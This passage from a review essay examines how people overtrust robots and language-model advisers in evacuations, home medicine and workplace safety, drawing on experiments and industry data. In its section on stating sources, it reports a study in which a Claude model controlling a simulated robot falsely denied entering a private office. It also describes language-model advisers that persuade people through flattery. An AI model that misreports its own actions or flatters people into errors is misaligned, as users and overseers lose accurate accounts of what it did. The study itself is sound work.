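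Suppose the planner chooses a north door 20 metres away and passes the words "north exit" to the speech program. The robot announces that the north exit is the closest and that the way is clear. The first claim might come from a stored floor plan, but nothing in the speech program's input supports the second. Halfway there, the range sensor detects furniture stacked against the door. The planner marks the route as blocked and stops the robot while it searches for another, but the system does not send this information to the speech program. When the visitor asks why they have stopped, the program's input still gives the north exit as the destination, so the robot replies that it is waiting for other people and that the visitor should go on ahead.

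The sensor and the planner both worked properly in this example. The robot's stop was the visitor's best clue that something was wrong, but its spoken answer made the stop seem normal. If the robot had said nothing, the visitor would have wondered why it had stopped.

The same gap can cause undertrust. If the planner avoids the nearest door because of heat behind it, but the robot claims that the further door is closer, a visitor who knows the building will know the claim is false. They may then stop following the robot, even though its route was right, and walk towards the fire.

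In other robots, the language model also decides where to go, but its explanation may still be inaccurate. Mazzola and colleagues warn that such explanations can mislead because the model invents facts or because the explanations do not reflect its internal reasoning.

Many people do not suspect that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its decision. Kim's team also watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses at least partly explained how it had reached its answer, and only three firmly rejected that idea.

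Palod and colleagues found something similar when one model produced the answers and a different model wrote one-sided explanations afterwards. Participants rated 83% of those explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of displays of the first model's actual working. People might therefore think a robot explains its choice of route especially well, even if the program that produces its speech had no part in choosing the route.

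### Whether people take fluency for competence

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a review of the risks of relying on language models, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that current models tend to use confident, fluent wording whether or not they are right, and that people confuse polished style with reliability. Experiments on conversation give this premise some support, although none of those described here varied fluency while keeping the content of the advice the same.

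The most relevant studies are four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. In most conditions the adviser was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. It argued for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others, and never with a third group.

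| | Persuaded by an adviser that was always right | Persuaded by an adviser that was always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the correct answers soon discounted a bad adviser. Those who did not learn them were, if anything, persuaded more often by the adviser that was always wrong, even over five conversations, though the researchers found no significant effect of its record. This matters for evacuation because people find out whether a robot's directions were right only when they reach the door. Seeing the robot take a wrong turn beforehand gives them some feedback, but hearing a mistaken explanation that sounds right does not.

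Conversations with the language model also persuaded participants substantially more than a bare statement of which answer was correct. In the fourth experiment, participants trusted language-model advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Part of the advantage may not have come from reasoning, since flattering the participant was the tactic most closely associated with success.

Finding an adviser more trustworthy does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants allocated a donation after discussing it with a language model or another person, or without any advice. They rated the language model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it gave more facts and justified its recommendations more often. Yet the donations did not differ between the three groups. People may defer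 less to advice about a donation, which is partly a matter of personal values, than to advice about the way out of an unfamiliar building.

A body might add to the effect of fluent speech. *If I Can See You* (2026) reports interviews about AI companions that appear to stand in the user's surroundings. Participants thought a visible companion would earn more trust, and that its suggestions about where to walk could feel like directions to act on. One expected it to feel like "a real-time guide I trust". These are only expectations, though, and neither the drone experiments nor the Pepper study suggests that a more human-like robot always has more influence.

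An explanation could not have increased compliance in the main corridor experiment, where everyone followed the robot anyway. It could matter more to people who hesitate, such as those who stopped at the dark room or refused to follow the virtual robot into danger. They had noticed that something was wrong, and a plausible reason might have changed their minds.

### Confident and hedged wording

If confident wording encourages people to rely on a robot, hedged wording such as "I think this exit is clear, but I can't see the door" might make them more careful. Ibrahim and colleagues cite several experiments in which signs of uncertainty changed how much people relied on AI. Kim and colleagues report that in tests of uncertain phrasing and of highlighting doubtful passages, only some methods helped people rely on a language model when they should.

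Hedging makes people safer only if the robot hedges more often when it is wrong. Suppose a robot picks a safe exit 90 times in 100, and a visitor knows another exit that has an 80% chance of being safe. A visitor who always follows the robot reaches safety 90% of the time. Now suppose the robot hedges on 6 of its 10 wrong instructions and 9 of its 90 right ones. Hedged instructions are then right only 60% of the time, so taking the known exit whenever the robot hedges raises the visitor's chance of safety to 93%. If the robot instead hedged on 15 instructions at random, taking the known exit after each hedge would lower that chance from 90% to 88.5%.

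A speech program without access to the robot's sensors therefore has difficulty hedging usefully. In the blocked-door example, the doubt should have been based on the range sensor's data. A language model given only the destination could have added "I think", but it would have had no basis for choosing when. Ibrahim and colleagues note that current models cannot reliably express how uncertain they are, even about their own answers.

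### Language models as evacuation guides

*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies that combined language models with robots. It lists keeping users' trust at an appropriate level as an open challenge, and notes that most of the evidence comes from brief encounters. Evacuation researchers have mostly used language models to imitate the people escaping. *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling* (2026), for example, simulates a crowd in a public square with a moving threat. Two other 2026 papers tested language models as guides, but not with real people.

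In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) described a building fire in text and asked each model to choose among four directions. A harder version added that the user's important thesis materials were elsewhere in the building. They ran each version 100 times per model.

| Model | Chose the exit, simple version | Chose the exit, version with thesis materials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |
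| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 46% |

In 32 of its 100 attempts at the harder version, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the user to fetch the documents. In one attempt it chose a server room, which was listed as a possible answer but wasn't in the description of the building. All 100 runs used the same prompt, so they show how consistently a model handled that situation but little about how it would handle others. A robot would also have to work out where it was from its cameras. In a separate test, models saw five frames from a short walk and had to say whether the path turned left or right. GPT-5 was right 64% of the time and the other 11 models between 37% and 53%, while guessing would give about 50%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

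The second test was closer to an evacuation. In *Guide Me Out*, Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026) used language models that can also interpret images to guide simulated civilians through city maps with 12 threats. Every civilian had a clear path to an exit at the start. Each turn, the guide saw the map from above and sent a message. Each civilian, also controlled by a language model, then chose the next step. The run ended after 20 turns.

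With individual messages, GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, almost never sent anyone into danger. When it gave short instructions on the hard map, 57.7% of civilians reached the exit, 2.3% ran into a threat, and 40.0% were still wandering when time ran out. When the guide described the situation before giving the instruction, 65.6% escaped. With one message shared by everybody, the best escape rate was 54.6%. The smaller open models were much less safe. Even on the easy maps, one of them, Gemma, lost 15.7% of civilians when the threats stood still and 45.6% when they moved. The researchers did not test GPT-5.4 with moving threats because of the cost.

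Gonella and colleagues treat running out of time as acceptable because the civilians are unharmed, but it might not be acceptable in a building filling with smoke. The guide also had a complete and accurate view of the map, which a robot in a corridor would lack. Still, the low rate of contact with threats suggests that a capable model with good information can give mostly safe directions.

Neither paper measured trust, but together with the chatbot experiments, they show that language models can give bad evacuation advice and that people often accept bad advice from them. This suggests that people would sometimes follow a fluent robot the wrong way, but we don't know how much more often than they would follow a silent one.

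### When an explanation exposes the error

An explanation can help people by giving them something to check, as a video experiment with a home robot shows. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) asked 176 people to imagine using a robot that manages a family's medicines. The robot announced at 4 pm that a dose was due, but the user remembered the time as 5 pm. For half of the participants, the robot only repeated the information when questioned. For the others, it also explained that someone had updated the schedule from an iPad through the family's shared account.

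Among those who chose one of the two times, 73% followed the robot when it gave no explanation and 63% when it gave a detailed one. The difference was not significant, but the explanation did not produce the large increase implied by the four-step argument. It did change what people thought had happened. The share who thought the user had misremembered was 50% without the explanation and 22% with it, and the share who thought someone else had changed the schedule was 5% without it and 35% with it.

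The explanation therefore revealed one way the robot could be wrong, yet most people who heard it still followed the robot. They were not necessarily mistaken, because the story never gives the correct time. The researchers also wrote the robot's words themselves. A language model without access to the schedule's history could not have mentioned the iPad, and might have given a more reassuring reason.

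In Kim's experiment, sources lowered people's agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. But people spent about half a minute longer on a wrong answer when it came with links, which is as long as participants in the online office had to escape. Even without time pressure, 189 of Kim's 308 participants never opened a link. In a corridor, the closest thing to a source would be something the visitor can see at once, such as an exit sign or daylight through a door.

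People can also question a robot that can answer. The dormitory robot at Harvard had no answer to the question about card access. A language model would have produced one, which might have been false or a truthful admission, depending on what information the model had.

Being able to ask questions may do little to protect people from overtrust. Kim's participants were much less likely to have a follow-up question once they had read an explanation, even when the answer was wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people answering medical questions checked facts significantly less when they had access to an AI system, and did worse. People who do ask may only get more explanation of the same kind. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people did three tasks with a language model into which the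 researchers had planted plausible misinformation. Some of those who relied on the model most hesitated at first and asked follow-up questions, but eventually accepted its response.

Questions are more likely to expose a robot's error if the answer depends on something other than the speech program. If the robot has to check its camera before replying, "Can you see the door from here?" is more useful than "Are you sure?", which the speech program can answer by itself with another fluent sentence.

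### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

Better models make fewer mistakes, which is a good reply to this argument, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to catch. People can easily reject directions to a server room that the building does not seem to have, or an explanation that contradicts itself. As models improve, these crude errors are likely to disappear first, and more of the remaining ones will probably come with consistent, plausible explanations.

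People also have less reason to check a robot that is nearly always right. Suppose a building has two exits, only one of which is safe, and a visitor remembers the right one with probability 0.90, independently of the robot's errors. If the robot is right with probability 0.70, the visitor is right in about four of five disagreements and should ignore the robot, which would catch nine in ten of its errors. If the robot is right with probability 0.99, it is right in about 11 of 12 disagreements, so a sensible visitor would always follow it and catch none of its errors.

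The better robot is still much safer overall, so its harder-to-catch errors are not in themselves a reason to prefer a worse model. Visitors go the wrong way 10% of the time when they rely on memory and only 1% of the time when they follow the better robot.

The danger comes when a robot is reliable on ordinary days but unreliable in a fire, for instance because smoke covers its camera. If its reliability falls from 0.99 to 0.70 without the visitor realising, they will keep following it and go the wrong way 30% of the time, three times as often as if they had trusted their memory. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people would be slow to notice. In the first experiment, 24 people heard an adviser argue for a false answer after it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and it persuaded them significantly more often than chance. A robot's language model could keep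 producing equally fluent speech after the camera failed, so people would hear no sign of the failure.

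## Safety instructions from humanoids in homes and workplaces

By December 2026, makers had shipped tens of thousands of humanoids, but few worked in homes. No published experiment seems to have tested how owners or workers on an ordinary shift respond when a humanoid gives them a wrong safety instruction. The closest evidence comes from the laboratory studies and an online experiment with a medicine robot. It also helps to work out what a robot would have to know to get each instruction right.

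### Where humanoids worked in late 2026

The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year up to then, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Most of the growth came from robots serving the public in parks, shops and similar places. Almost all the humanoids came from China. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026), a guide updated on 30 November, describes the American makers Tesla, Figure and 1X as still ramping up.

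*Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports Counterpoint's breakdown of humanoid robot shipments by use for the first half of 2026. Entertainment, research, education and data collection together accounted for more than 60% of shipments, guiding visitors and shoppers for about 19%, manufacturing for 13% and warehousing for 5%. All other uses, including homes, accounted for at most about 3%.

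Robots that guide people are the most relevant to overtrust at present, because their job is to tell people where to go. 杨 lists unstaffed pharmacies among the shops that use humanoids and reports that humanoids are gradually becoming routine in transport hubs. A robot that directs passengers to a platform may also be the nearest thing to ask when an alarm sounds.

In warehouses, humanoids mostly move goods. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at the logistics company GXO's site in Georgia. GXO may also take up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Workers near these robots have more reason to worry about being injured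 by them than about getting bad advice from them. This may be different in offices. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* lists humanoids from the Chinese maker AgiBot at the Tokyo headquarters of the property company Mitsubishi Estate.

The best-documented home model is 1X's NEO, which is 5 feet 6 inches tall and has a built-in language model. The product page, *NEO*, invites owners to ask the robot anything, including for "advice". 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has compared its conversation to ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. In April 2026, 1X's *NEO Factory* reported that customers had reserved 10,000 robots in five days. It promised the first deliveries that year, but the robots then leaving the factory went first to 1X staff for development and testing in homes.

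People still do much of the work attributed to home humanoids. Fortune (2026) reports that NEO performed none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, and that it sometimes falls over. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that Unitree, a large Chinese maker, has told customers that most tasks will need remote operation while its robots learn. In *Present-Day Developments*, De La Cruz (2026) describes a woman in San Francisco who hired a humanoid housekeeper from Tau Robotics, controlled by a human operator, for $30 an hour and thought it did a solid job.

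Remote operation makes it harder for owners to judge what the robot can do alone. Aroyo and colleagues warned that hidden operators in experiments could lead participants to credit a robot with human judgement, and a customer who has watched an operator tidy the kitchen through the robot might make the same mistake. 1X tells owners when a person is involved, because its experts supervise the robot at scheduled times. But few emergencies happen during a scheduled session, so an owner who smells gas at night would probably be talking to the language model alone.

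1X publishes little about how far owners should rely on what NEO tells them. Neither the product page nor 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) sets limits on safety advice. The terms restrict the robot to personal, domestic use, describe its specifications as a general illustration and not a warranty, and leave the details to later terms of sale. Helping older or disabled people is a longer-term goal, and eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that the company is still refining those uses.

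Researchers have also studied the physical safety of robots more than the advice robots give. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most concerned physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with ethical and social matters, including users' trust.

### When a medicine robot contradicts someone's memory

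The medicine-robot experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest so far to testing a safety instruction in the home. The 176 participants (average age 41) each watched one of four videos filmed from a fictional user's point of view. The robot was a Furhat, a talking head with an animated face. The user comes home from a mindfulness class and asks the robot to record it. The robot does so, then gives the 4 pm medicine reminder, which conflicts with the user's memory of 5 pm.

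The researchers varied whether the robot explained its record and how sociable it was. The sociable robot greeted the user, introduced itself, recalled earlier conversations, showed empathy and gestured as it spoke. The less sociable robot gave only the necessary information. Participants then imagined they were the user and decided when to take the medicine.

| Robot in the video | Took it at the robot's time | Took it at the remembered time | Refused or gave another answer |
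|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable, no explanation | 34 | 9 | 2 |
| Sociable, with explanation | 28 | 13 | 2 |
| Brief, no explanation | 27 | 13 | 3 |
| Brief, with explanation | 24 | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 113 | 53 | 10 |

Of the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 68% sided with the robot, which is significantly more than half. Neither the explanation nor the robot's manner made a significant difference.

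Most people still sided with the robot when it explained itself, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of transparency. The robot that explained itself persuaded 11 percentage points fewer people, with a 95% interval from about 25 points fewer to 3 points more. The sociable robot persuaded about 12 points more people than the brief one, with a similarly wide interval.

People's choices were closely linked to what they thought had caused the disagreement. Of the 63 who thought the user had made a mistake, 55 (87%) took the medicine at the time the robot gave. So did 10 of the 16 who suspected a clock change, 16 of the 35 who blamed the robot, and 12 of the 35 who thought somebody else had altered the robot's information.

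The explanation made far more people suspect that somebody had altered the schedule. If people with the same suspicion had sided with the robot equally often whichever video they saw, this change alone would have lowered the share of participants siding with the robot by about 15 percentage points. The share actually fell by about 10 points, so the explanation may have helped more than the significance test indicates. However, participants chose a time before they gave a reason, and some may have picked a reason that justified their choice.

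Wang and colleagues describe the results as a tendency towards overtrust. That description is doubtful for many participants, because a written schedule is usually more reliable than memory. If the schedule is right 95% of the time and the user's memory 80% of the time, the schedule is right in about five out of six disagreements. Learning that someone edited the schedule from a shared account could make memory the better guide, although the edit might have been a correction. If the edit lowers the schedule's reliability to 70%, memory is right in about five out of eight disagreements.

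The 16 people who blamed the robot and still took the medicine at the time it gave are more likely cases of overtrust. But the paper names no medicine, so even they may have reasoned that an hour would make little difference. Their questionnaire answers would not have identified them, because people who sided with the robot did not rate its performance significantly higher than people who sided with memory did (4.68 and 4.25 out of 7).

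The design also made it easy to side with the robot. The disputed memory belonged to a character in a video, and people probably doubt a stranger's memory more readily than their own. The best response in real life would be to read the label or call a pharmacist, but participants could give that answer only by choosing "Other", which nine did. The study therefore shows which source people prefer when they have to pick one, but not how many would check.

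People in a home can change a robot's information, a cause of error that the evacuation experiments lacked. A partner or child can do this by accident, and the researchers warn that an abusive partner could do it on purpose. The robot might then work as designed and still tell someone to take the wrong medicine. Factories and laboratories restrict who can alter a robot's settings, but such restrictions are harder to apply to a robot that a whole family uses.

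### What each instruction would require

A person might ask a robot about many things besides a medicine schedule. The table compares six instructions a humanoid could plausibly give.

| Instruction | What the robot would need to know | How it could be wrong | What the person could check | How fast harm follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take this dose now | Who the person is, the current prescription, and doses already taken | Old schedule, wrong family member, repeated dose | Label, pill box, pharmacist | Minutes to days, depending on the drug |
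| That smell isn't gas | The concentration of gas in the air | No gas sensor, or a leak in another room | Their own nose, a gas alarm | Instantly, if a spark ignites the gas |
| Put out the pan this way | What is burning, and whether the heat is on | Mistaking burning oil for something else | What they were cooking | Seconds |
| Help her up from the floor | Injuries to the head, neck or hip | A fracture that no camera can see | Whether she is in pain and can move | At once if lifting worsens an injury, hours if she lies there |
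| This machine is isolated | Every power supply and any stored energy | Wrong machine, or a switch that is off while a part stays live | Their own lock, a test start, a voltage tester | Under a second after a restart |
| Leave by this door | Fire, smoke and locks along the whole route | Old floor plan, or a fire out of the robot's sight | Exit signs, smoke, heat from the door | Minutes |

#### A medicine dose

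A humanoid's camera can read a medicine label but cannot show what someone swallowed before the robot entered the room. The most dangerous mistake is therefore probably a repeated dose, rather than one taken an hour early. Many medicines leave time to check, so overtrust need not do much harm if the person pauses, but an extra dose of insulin or a strong painkiller can become an emergency within an hour.

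#### A smell of gas

NEO's specifications list two cameras and four microphones, but no gas or smoke sensor. A robot with only those sensors would depend on its owner to report a gas smell. It could then give the standard advice to leave without touching any switches and call for help from outside. But neither the robot nor a remote operator could smell the room, so neither would have any basis for saying the smell was harmless.

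The owner's nose is also fallible, because people get used to a smell and many lose sensitivity with age. But staying during a real leak is much worse than leaving for nothing. If it is 1,000 times as bad, leaving is the better choice whenever the chance of a leak is above one in 1,000. If the owner smells gas and a robot that is right 99% of the time says there is none, a 1% chance of a leak remains, which is ten times the threshold. Staying because the robot said so would be overtrust, even with a robot that accurate.

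#### A pan fire

Burning oil leaves little time to think. Water thrown on it turns to steam and can spray flaming oil across the kitchen within a second. The usual advice is to turn off the heat if that is safe, leave the pan where it is, cover it, and get out if the fire spreads. A language model's training data probably includes this advice many times, but applying it is difficult because burning oil and a burning tea towel produce flames that look much the same on camera.

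The cook knows what was in the pan, so a robot could ask, or could give advice that is safe whether or not it was oil. A cook who knows not to put water on burning oil can reject a bad instruction at once, but others would discover the mistake only after following it. In the online story about Jace, most people whose robot had made no mistakes were willing to work with it on a kitchen fire or leave the fire to it, so people might well listen to a robot that confidently gave wrong advice.

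#### Someone on the floor

Whether a humanoid tells a helper to lift someone who has fallen or to wait, the instruction can be wrong. Lifting someone with a broken hip or an injured neck can make the injury worse. Leaving an uninjured older person on a cold floor for hours can also cause serious harm, and an unconscious person may need help to breathe within minutes. The robot could ask about pain and watch for movement, but a person with dementia may not be able to answer, and a relative in a hurry may not wait for an answer.

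A robot's strength may tempt people to let it lift someone. 1X says NEO can lift 154 pounds (70 kilograms), about the weight of many adults, and carry 55 pounds. The company does not say that the robot can lift people. A family might assume that it can, and might take its offer to help as a sign that moving the person is safe.

#### A machine that may restart

Before working inside a machine, a maintenance worker has to isolate it by cutting off its power and anything else that could move it, such as compressed air or a raised weight. The worker usually fits a personal lock and then tries to start the machine to confirm that it won't run. A humanoid could see that a switch points to "off" or read the machine's status from the factory's network. Neither check proves that no energy remains, and two identical machines side by side are easy to confuse.

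Workers can best check a robot's guidance when it reports that a machine is safe to work on, because they can test the machine themselves, but this is also when they are most tempted to skip the check. Suppose a maintenance team isolates 20 machines a week, and the robot wrongly declares a live machine safe once in 1,000 reports. The team can expect one such error over 50 working weeks. Testing every machine would almost certainly catch it, but after hundreds of correct reports, workers might see no obvious reason to keep testing. Automation bias could lead them to stop even if nobody ever decided to trust the robot with their life.

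#### The way out

People at home or at work usually know their exits much better than the participants in the corridor experiment did. This makes *k*, the safety of the best alternative, higher, so the robot has to be more reliable before it makes sense to follow it. A humanoid that can sense only its own corridor has little information that a regular occupant lacks. One connected to every smoke detector in the building might detect that the usual staircase is full of smoke, but it could look identical to the first robot and give the same instruction.

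### How homes differ from the laboratory

The differences between a home and a laboratory do not all push in the same direction.

| Difference | Likely effect on overtrust | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No researchers to please | Lowers compliance | Indirect, but fairly good |
| Months of reliable chores | Raises it for rare hazards | Fair, mostly from an imagined trip |
| Nobody else to consult | Probably raises it | Mixed |
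| Children | Probably raises it | Almost none |
| Memory loss | Unclear, but errors are harder to catch | Almost none |

If participants in the corridor experiment followed the robot mainly because they had agreed to take part in a study, robots should be less likely to mislead owners at home, who have made no such agreement. The Harvard dormitory experiment gives this some support, since most residents who met the plain robot alone did not let it in. But that robot was unfamiliar and had no obvious purpose, whereas owners have bought their robots and given them jobs to do, so they may trust them more.

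Of these differences, familiarity with the robot most clearly makes overtrust more likely. In the cat-feeding experiment, a run of successes soon outweighed an early demonstration of failure. Most successes in a home would also be at tasks unrelated to emergencies, such as folding laundry, and even a year of them would give the owner no evidence about how the robot would handle a gas leak.

Long use could also teach owners what their robot is bad at. Jones and colleagues found that people who learned the right answers soon gave less weight to a bad adviser. Owners get such feedback on chores, because they can see a broken plate, but seldom on safety advice, because a wrong answer about a smell has no visible result unless there was a gas leak.

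Someone who lives alone has nobody to point out that a robot's instruction sounds odd. In the online evacuations, a crowd running the other way drew many people away from the robot. But the groups at the Harvard dormitory showed that company does not always make people more careful. A relative in the next room is a safeguard only if the owner asks for their opinion and they are willing to disagree.

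The evacuation experiments mostly recruited students and other adults, so they provide little evidence about children. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) states that the four-legged robot is not intended for use in homes, or near children or others who may not appreciate its hazards, except as the documentation provides. This warning is about operating the robot, not following its advice, but a child who cannot judge the robot's hazards is unlikely to be able to judge its advice.

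People with memory loss who know that their memory is poor have good reason to trust a robot's record over their own recollection, so their reliance on it may be well calibrated. But they may also be unable to notice when the record is wrong, or to remember that they have already taken their tablets. Even if their trust matches the robot's average reliability, each error could do them more harm than it would do to someone else. The medicine study gives only a hint about such users. In it, 36% of participants blamed a mistake by the fictional user, although nothing in the story suggested that the user had a poor memory. A carer or relative might be even more ready to dismiss a correct objection from a real patient with memory loss.

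### How workplaces differ from the laboratory

Most evidence from real workplaces comes from cases in which professionals relied too much or too little on machines that were not humanoids. The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* and the rejected paper-mill controllers show that trained people make both errors, but not how often.

| Difference | Likely effect on overtrust | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Lowers it for hazards the training covers | Weak |
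| Fixed procedures | Lower it if they require an independent check | Weak |
| Supervisors | Could raise or lower it | Mixed |
| Pressure to comply | Raises compliance more than trust | Fair for dull tasks, weak for dangerous ones |

Training should help most when it gives workers a specific test that does not depend on the robot, such as trying to start a machine after locking it off. General experience may help less. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers knew how to navigate, but they had little reason to use that knowledge because the system had seemed reliable. Workers also take part in fire drills, so they are more likely than visitors to know a second way out.

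A written procedure can protect even people who trust the robot completely, if it still tells them to make the check. But if an employer rewrites the procedure so that the humanoid confirms isolation and the worker signs, the worker's own test becomes an extra step that takes time and appears to question the system. The change would also give the robot an official role, which may have been one reason people followed the emergency robot in the corridor.

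Workers can ask a supervisor about a robot's instructions, while people at home often have nobody to ask. But a supervisor who has told staff to follow the robot gives it authority, and workers may reasonably assume that the company has tested it. Experiments on robot authority give inconsistent results. In the file-renaming study and the one by Geiskkovitch and colleagues, many people obeyed a robot that directed their work, but neither study put anybody in danger.

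Pressure to comply can cause harm even when people don't overtrust the robot. A warehouse worker who correctly suspects that an aisle is unsafe may still enter it when a robot tells them to, because refusing would slow the line and require an explanation. Demand characteristics are usually a flaw in an experiment, but they may make the laboratory resemble the workplace here, because a participant can feel obliged to a researcher much as an employee feels obliged to a manager. The stakes differ, since employees have more to lose by refusing and may also be in more danger if they obey.

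These differences make it unwise to apply the 59% from the virtual fires and shootings, or the 13 out of 13 from the corridor, to any home or workplace. The laboratory studies do support expecting that some people will follow a wrong instruction despite signs of trouble, and that the share will probably be higher when they cannot see the error and have no quick way to check.

### When the robot is right and nobody listens

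Overtrust does the most damage when a robot says that something dangerous is safe, and undertrust when it correctly warns about something that seems safe. For example, an owner who smells nothing may ignore a warning from a robot connected to a gas alarm, and a worker who sees a clear staircase may ignore a warning from a robot that has data from the floor below.

It can be reasonable to obey a warning system even if most of its warnings are false. Suppose a home robot with a gas detector gives one false alarm a month, and a real leak happens once in ten years. Only one warning in 121 is real. If the family spends ten minutes outside each time, the false alarms take up 20 hours over the decade. Under the earlier standard, leaving makes sense whenever the chance of a leak is above one in 1,000, so they should go out every time. This would not be overtrust, because leaving exposes them to hardly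 any risk.

A family probably would not keep going outside for false alarms for ten years. After doing so 50 times, they may stay in during a real leak. Improving the detector would reduce the false alarms, but making it less sensitive could cause it to miss a leak.

Ordinary clumsiness may have a similar effect. In the kitchen-fire story, a large majority did not trust a robot with the fire after it had made severe mistakes in household chores. That distrust is sensible if the robot is about to handle a burning pan, but much less so if it is only passing on a signal from a smoke detector, because the robot's clumsiness doesn't affect the detector. An owner who has seen a humanoid fall over might not make that distinction when woken at night.

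The medicine study doesn't address the risk of ignoring a robot that is right, because it never establishes the correct time for the medicine. If the robot was right, the 53 people who sided with their memory would have taken the medicine an hour late, which often does little harm. If the robot had instead correctly told users that they had already taken the dose, those who sided with their memory would have taken it twice.

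## Ways to keep people from following a robot that is wrong

A safeguard against overtrust should make people less likely to follow a robot when it is wrong without making them ignore it when it is right. Few experiments have measured both effects. Much of the evidence comes from studies of other problems, such as a delivery robot stuck at a puddle.

### Showing uncertainty

A robot can show how sure it is with words, a number, a light or a hesitant movement. This helps if the robot shows low confidence more often when it is wrong than when it is right, as in the earlier example of hedged directions.

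Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, tried such a signal on passers-by at a university in Sydney. Their robot was a white box on wheels, about 60 centimetres high, with an "on delivery" sign. It stopped in front of a puddle with leaves in it, which was safe to cross but could plausibly confuse a camera, and then flipped open a pair of lenses. Anyone who bent down to look in saw a picture with the object it was supposedly unsure about coloured in, along with a description of the problem and a request for help. Two hidden researchers controlled the robot, so its uncertainty was staged.

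Passers-by helped the robot 29 times in 15.5 hours. In interviews afterwards, ten people said they trusted it more, six said its uncertainty had made no real difference, and one trusted it less. Some thought asking for help showed intelligence, and others believed the robot would learn from their answer.

The people who helped the robot were unusual because they had chosen to stop. The researchers' estimates of foot traffic imply that about 13,000 people went past during the study. The helpers could also see the puddle and had nothing to lose if the robot got stuck. A person following a robot through smoke can't check its route so easily and has much more at stake.

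The rise in trust may also be a problem, because the robot had shown only that it could ask for help, not that it was reliable. If a similar display made people trust a guide robot with a faulty map, it would make overtrust worse. People can also miss the signal. Of 21 people who noticed the delivery robot but walked on, nine had not realised that it needed help, and two of them thought its waving flag was a greeting.

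*Uncertainty on Display* (2025) reports a similar effect for autonomous vehicles that showed pedestrians their exact level of confidence. The display increased trust and perceived safety, particularly when confidence was high. This added trust is useful if the vehicle is usually right when its confidence is high, but the paper warns that pedestrians may rely on such signals without assessing the traffic. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) says more generally that confidence displays need calibrating too, because the way a robot presents its confidence changes how people use it.

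A system could also estimate how much the person trusts it. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that subtracts the machine's estimated trustworthiness from the person's estimated trust. When the gap exceeds a threshold, the testbed displays a warning and sends a prompt to the language model. This method can miss overtrust if the system overestimates its own reliability. Suppose the threshold is 0.10, the person's trust is 0.98, and smoke on the camera has reduced the robot's true reliability to 0.70. If the system still estimates its reliability at 0.95, it calculates a gap of 0.03 and gives no warning, although the real gap is 0.28.

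A standing warning that the robot can make mistakes avoids that problem, but it may have little effect. Participants in the drone experiments were warned of this, according to UC Merced, and most still deferred to the robot. The experiments had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may still have helped a little.

### Stating the source of an instruction

A robot can give the basis for its instructions so that visitors have something to assess. Instead of only "Go left", it could say "Go left, because the smoke detector by the lift has just gone off". If it says "Go left, according to last year's floor plan", the visitor has reason to watch for changes.

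No published experiment seems to have tested such statements on a guide robot. The closest evidence comes from a chatbot study by Kim and colleagues. Links to sources made participants less likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers, but those participants had time to read.

The stated source also has to be true. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models by putting them in control of a simulated robot in six everyday situations. One model, Fable 5.1, denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the figure does not predict how often this would happen in a real office. It does show that a language model can give a false account of what its robot has done. Copying the source directly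 from the sensor log would be safer than letting the model write it.

Even a genuine source can mislead people if it sounds more authoritative than it is. A broken smoke detector, for example, still sounds official. Similarly, a box of cookies and an invented company name made a robot at a dormitory door look legitimate.

### Asking the person to check one fact first

Before giving an instruction, the robot could ask the person to look for one thing that would show the instruction was wrong. It might say, "Look through the glass. If you see smoke, don't open the door," or ask someone to read out the name on a medicine label.

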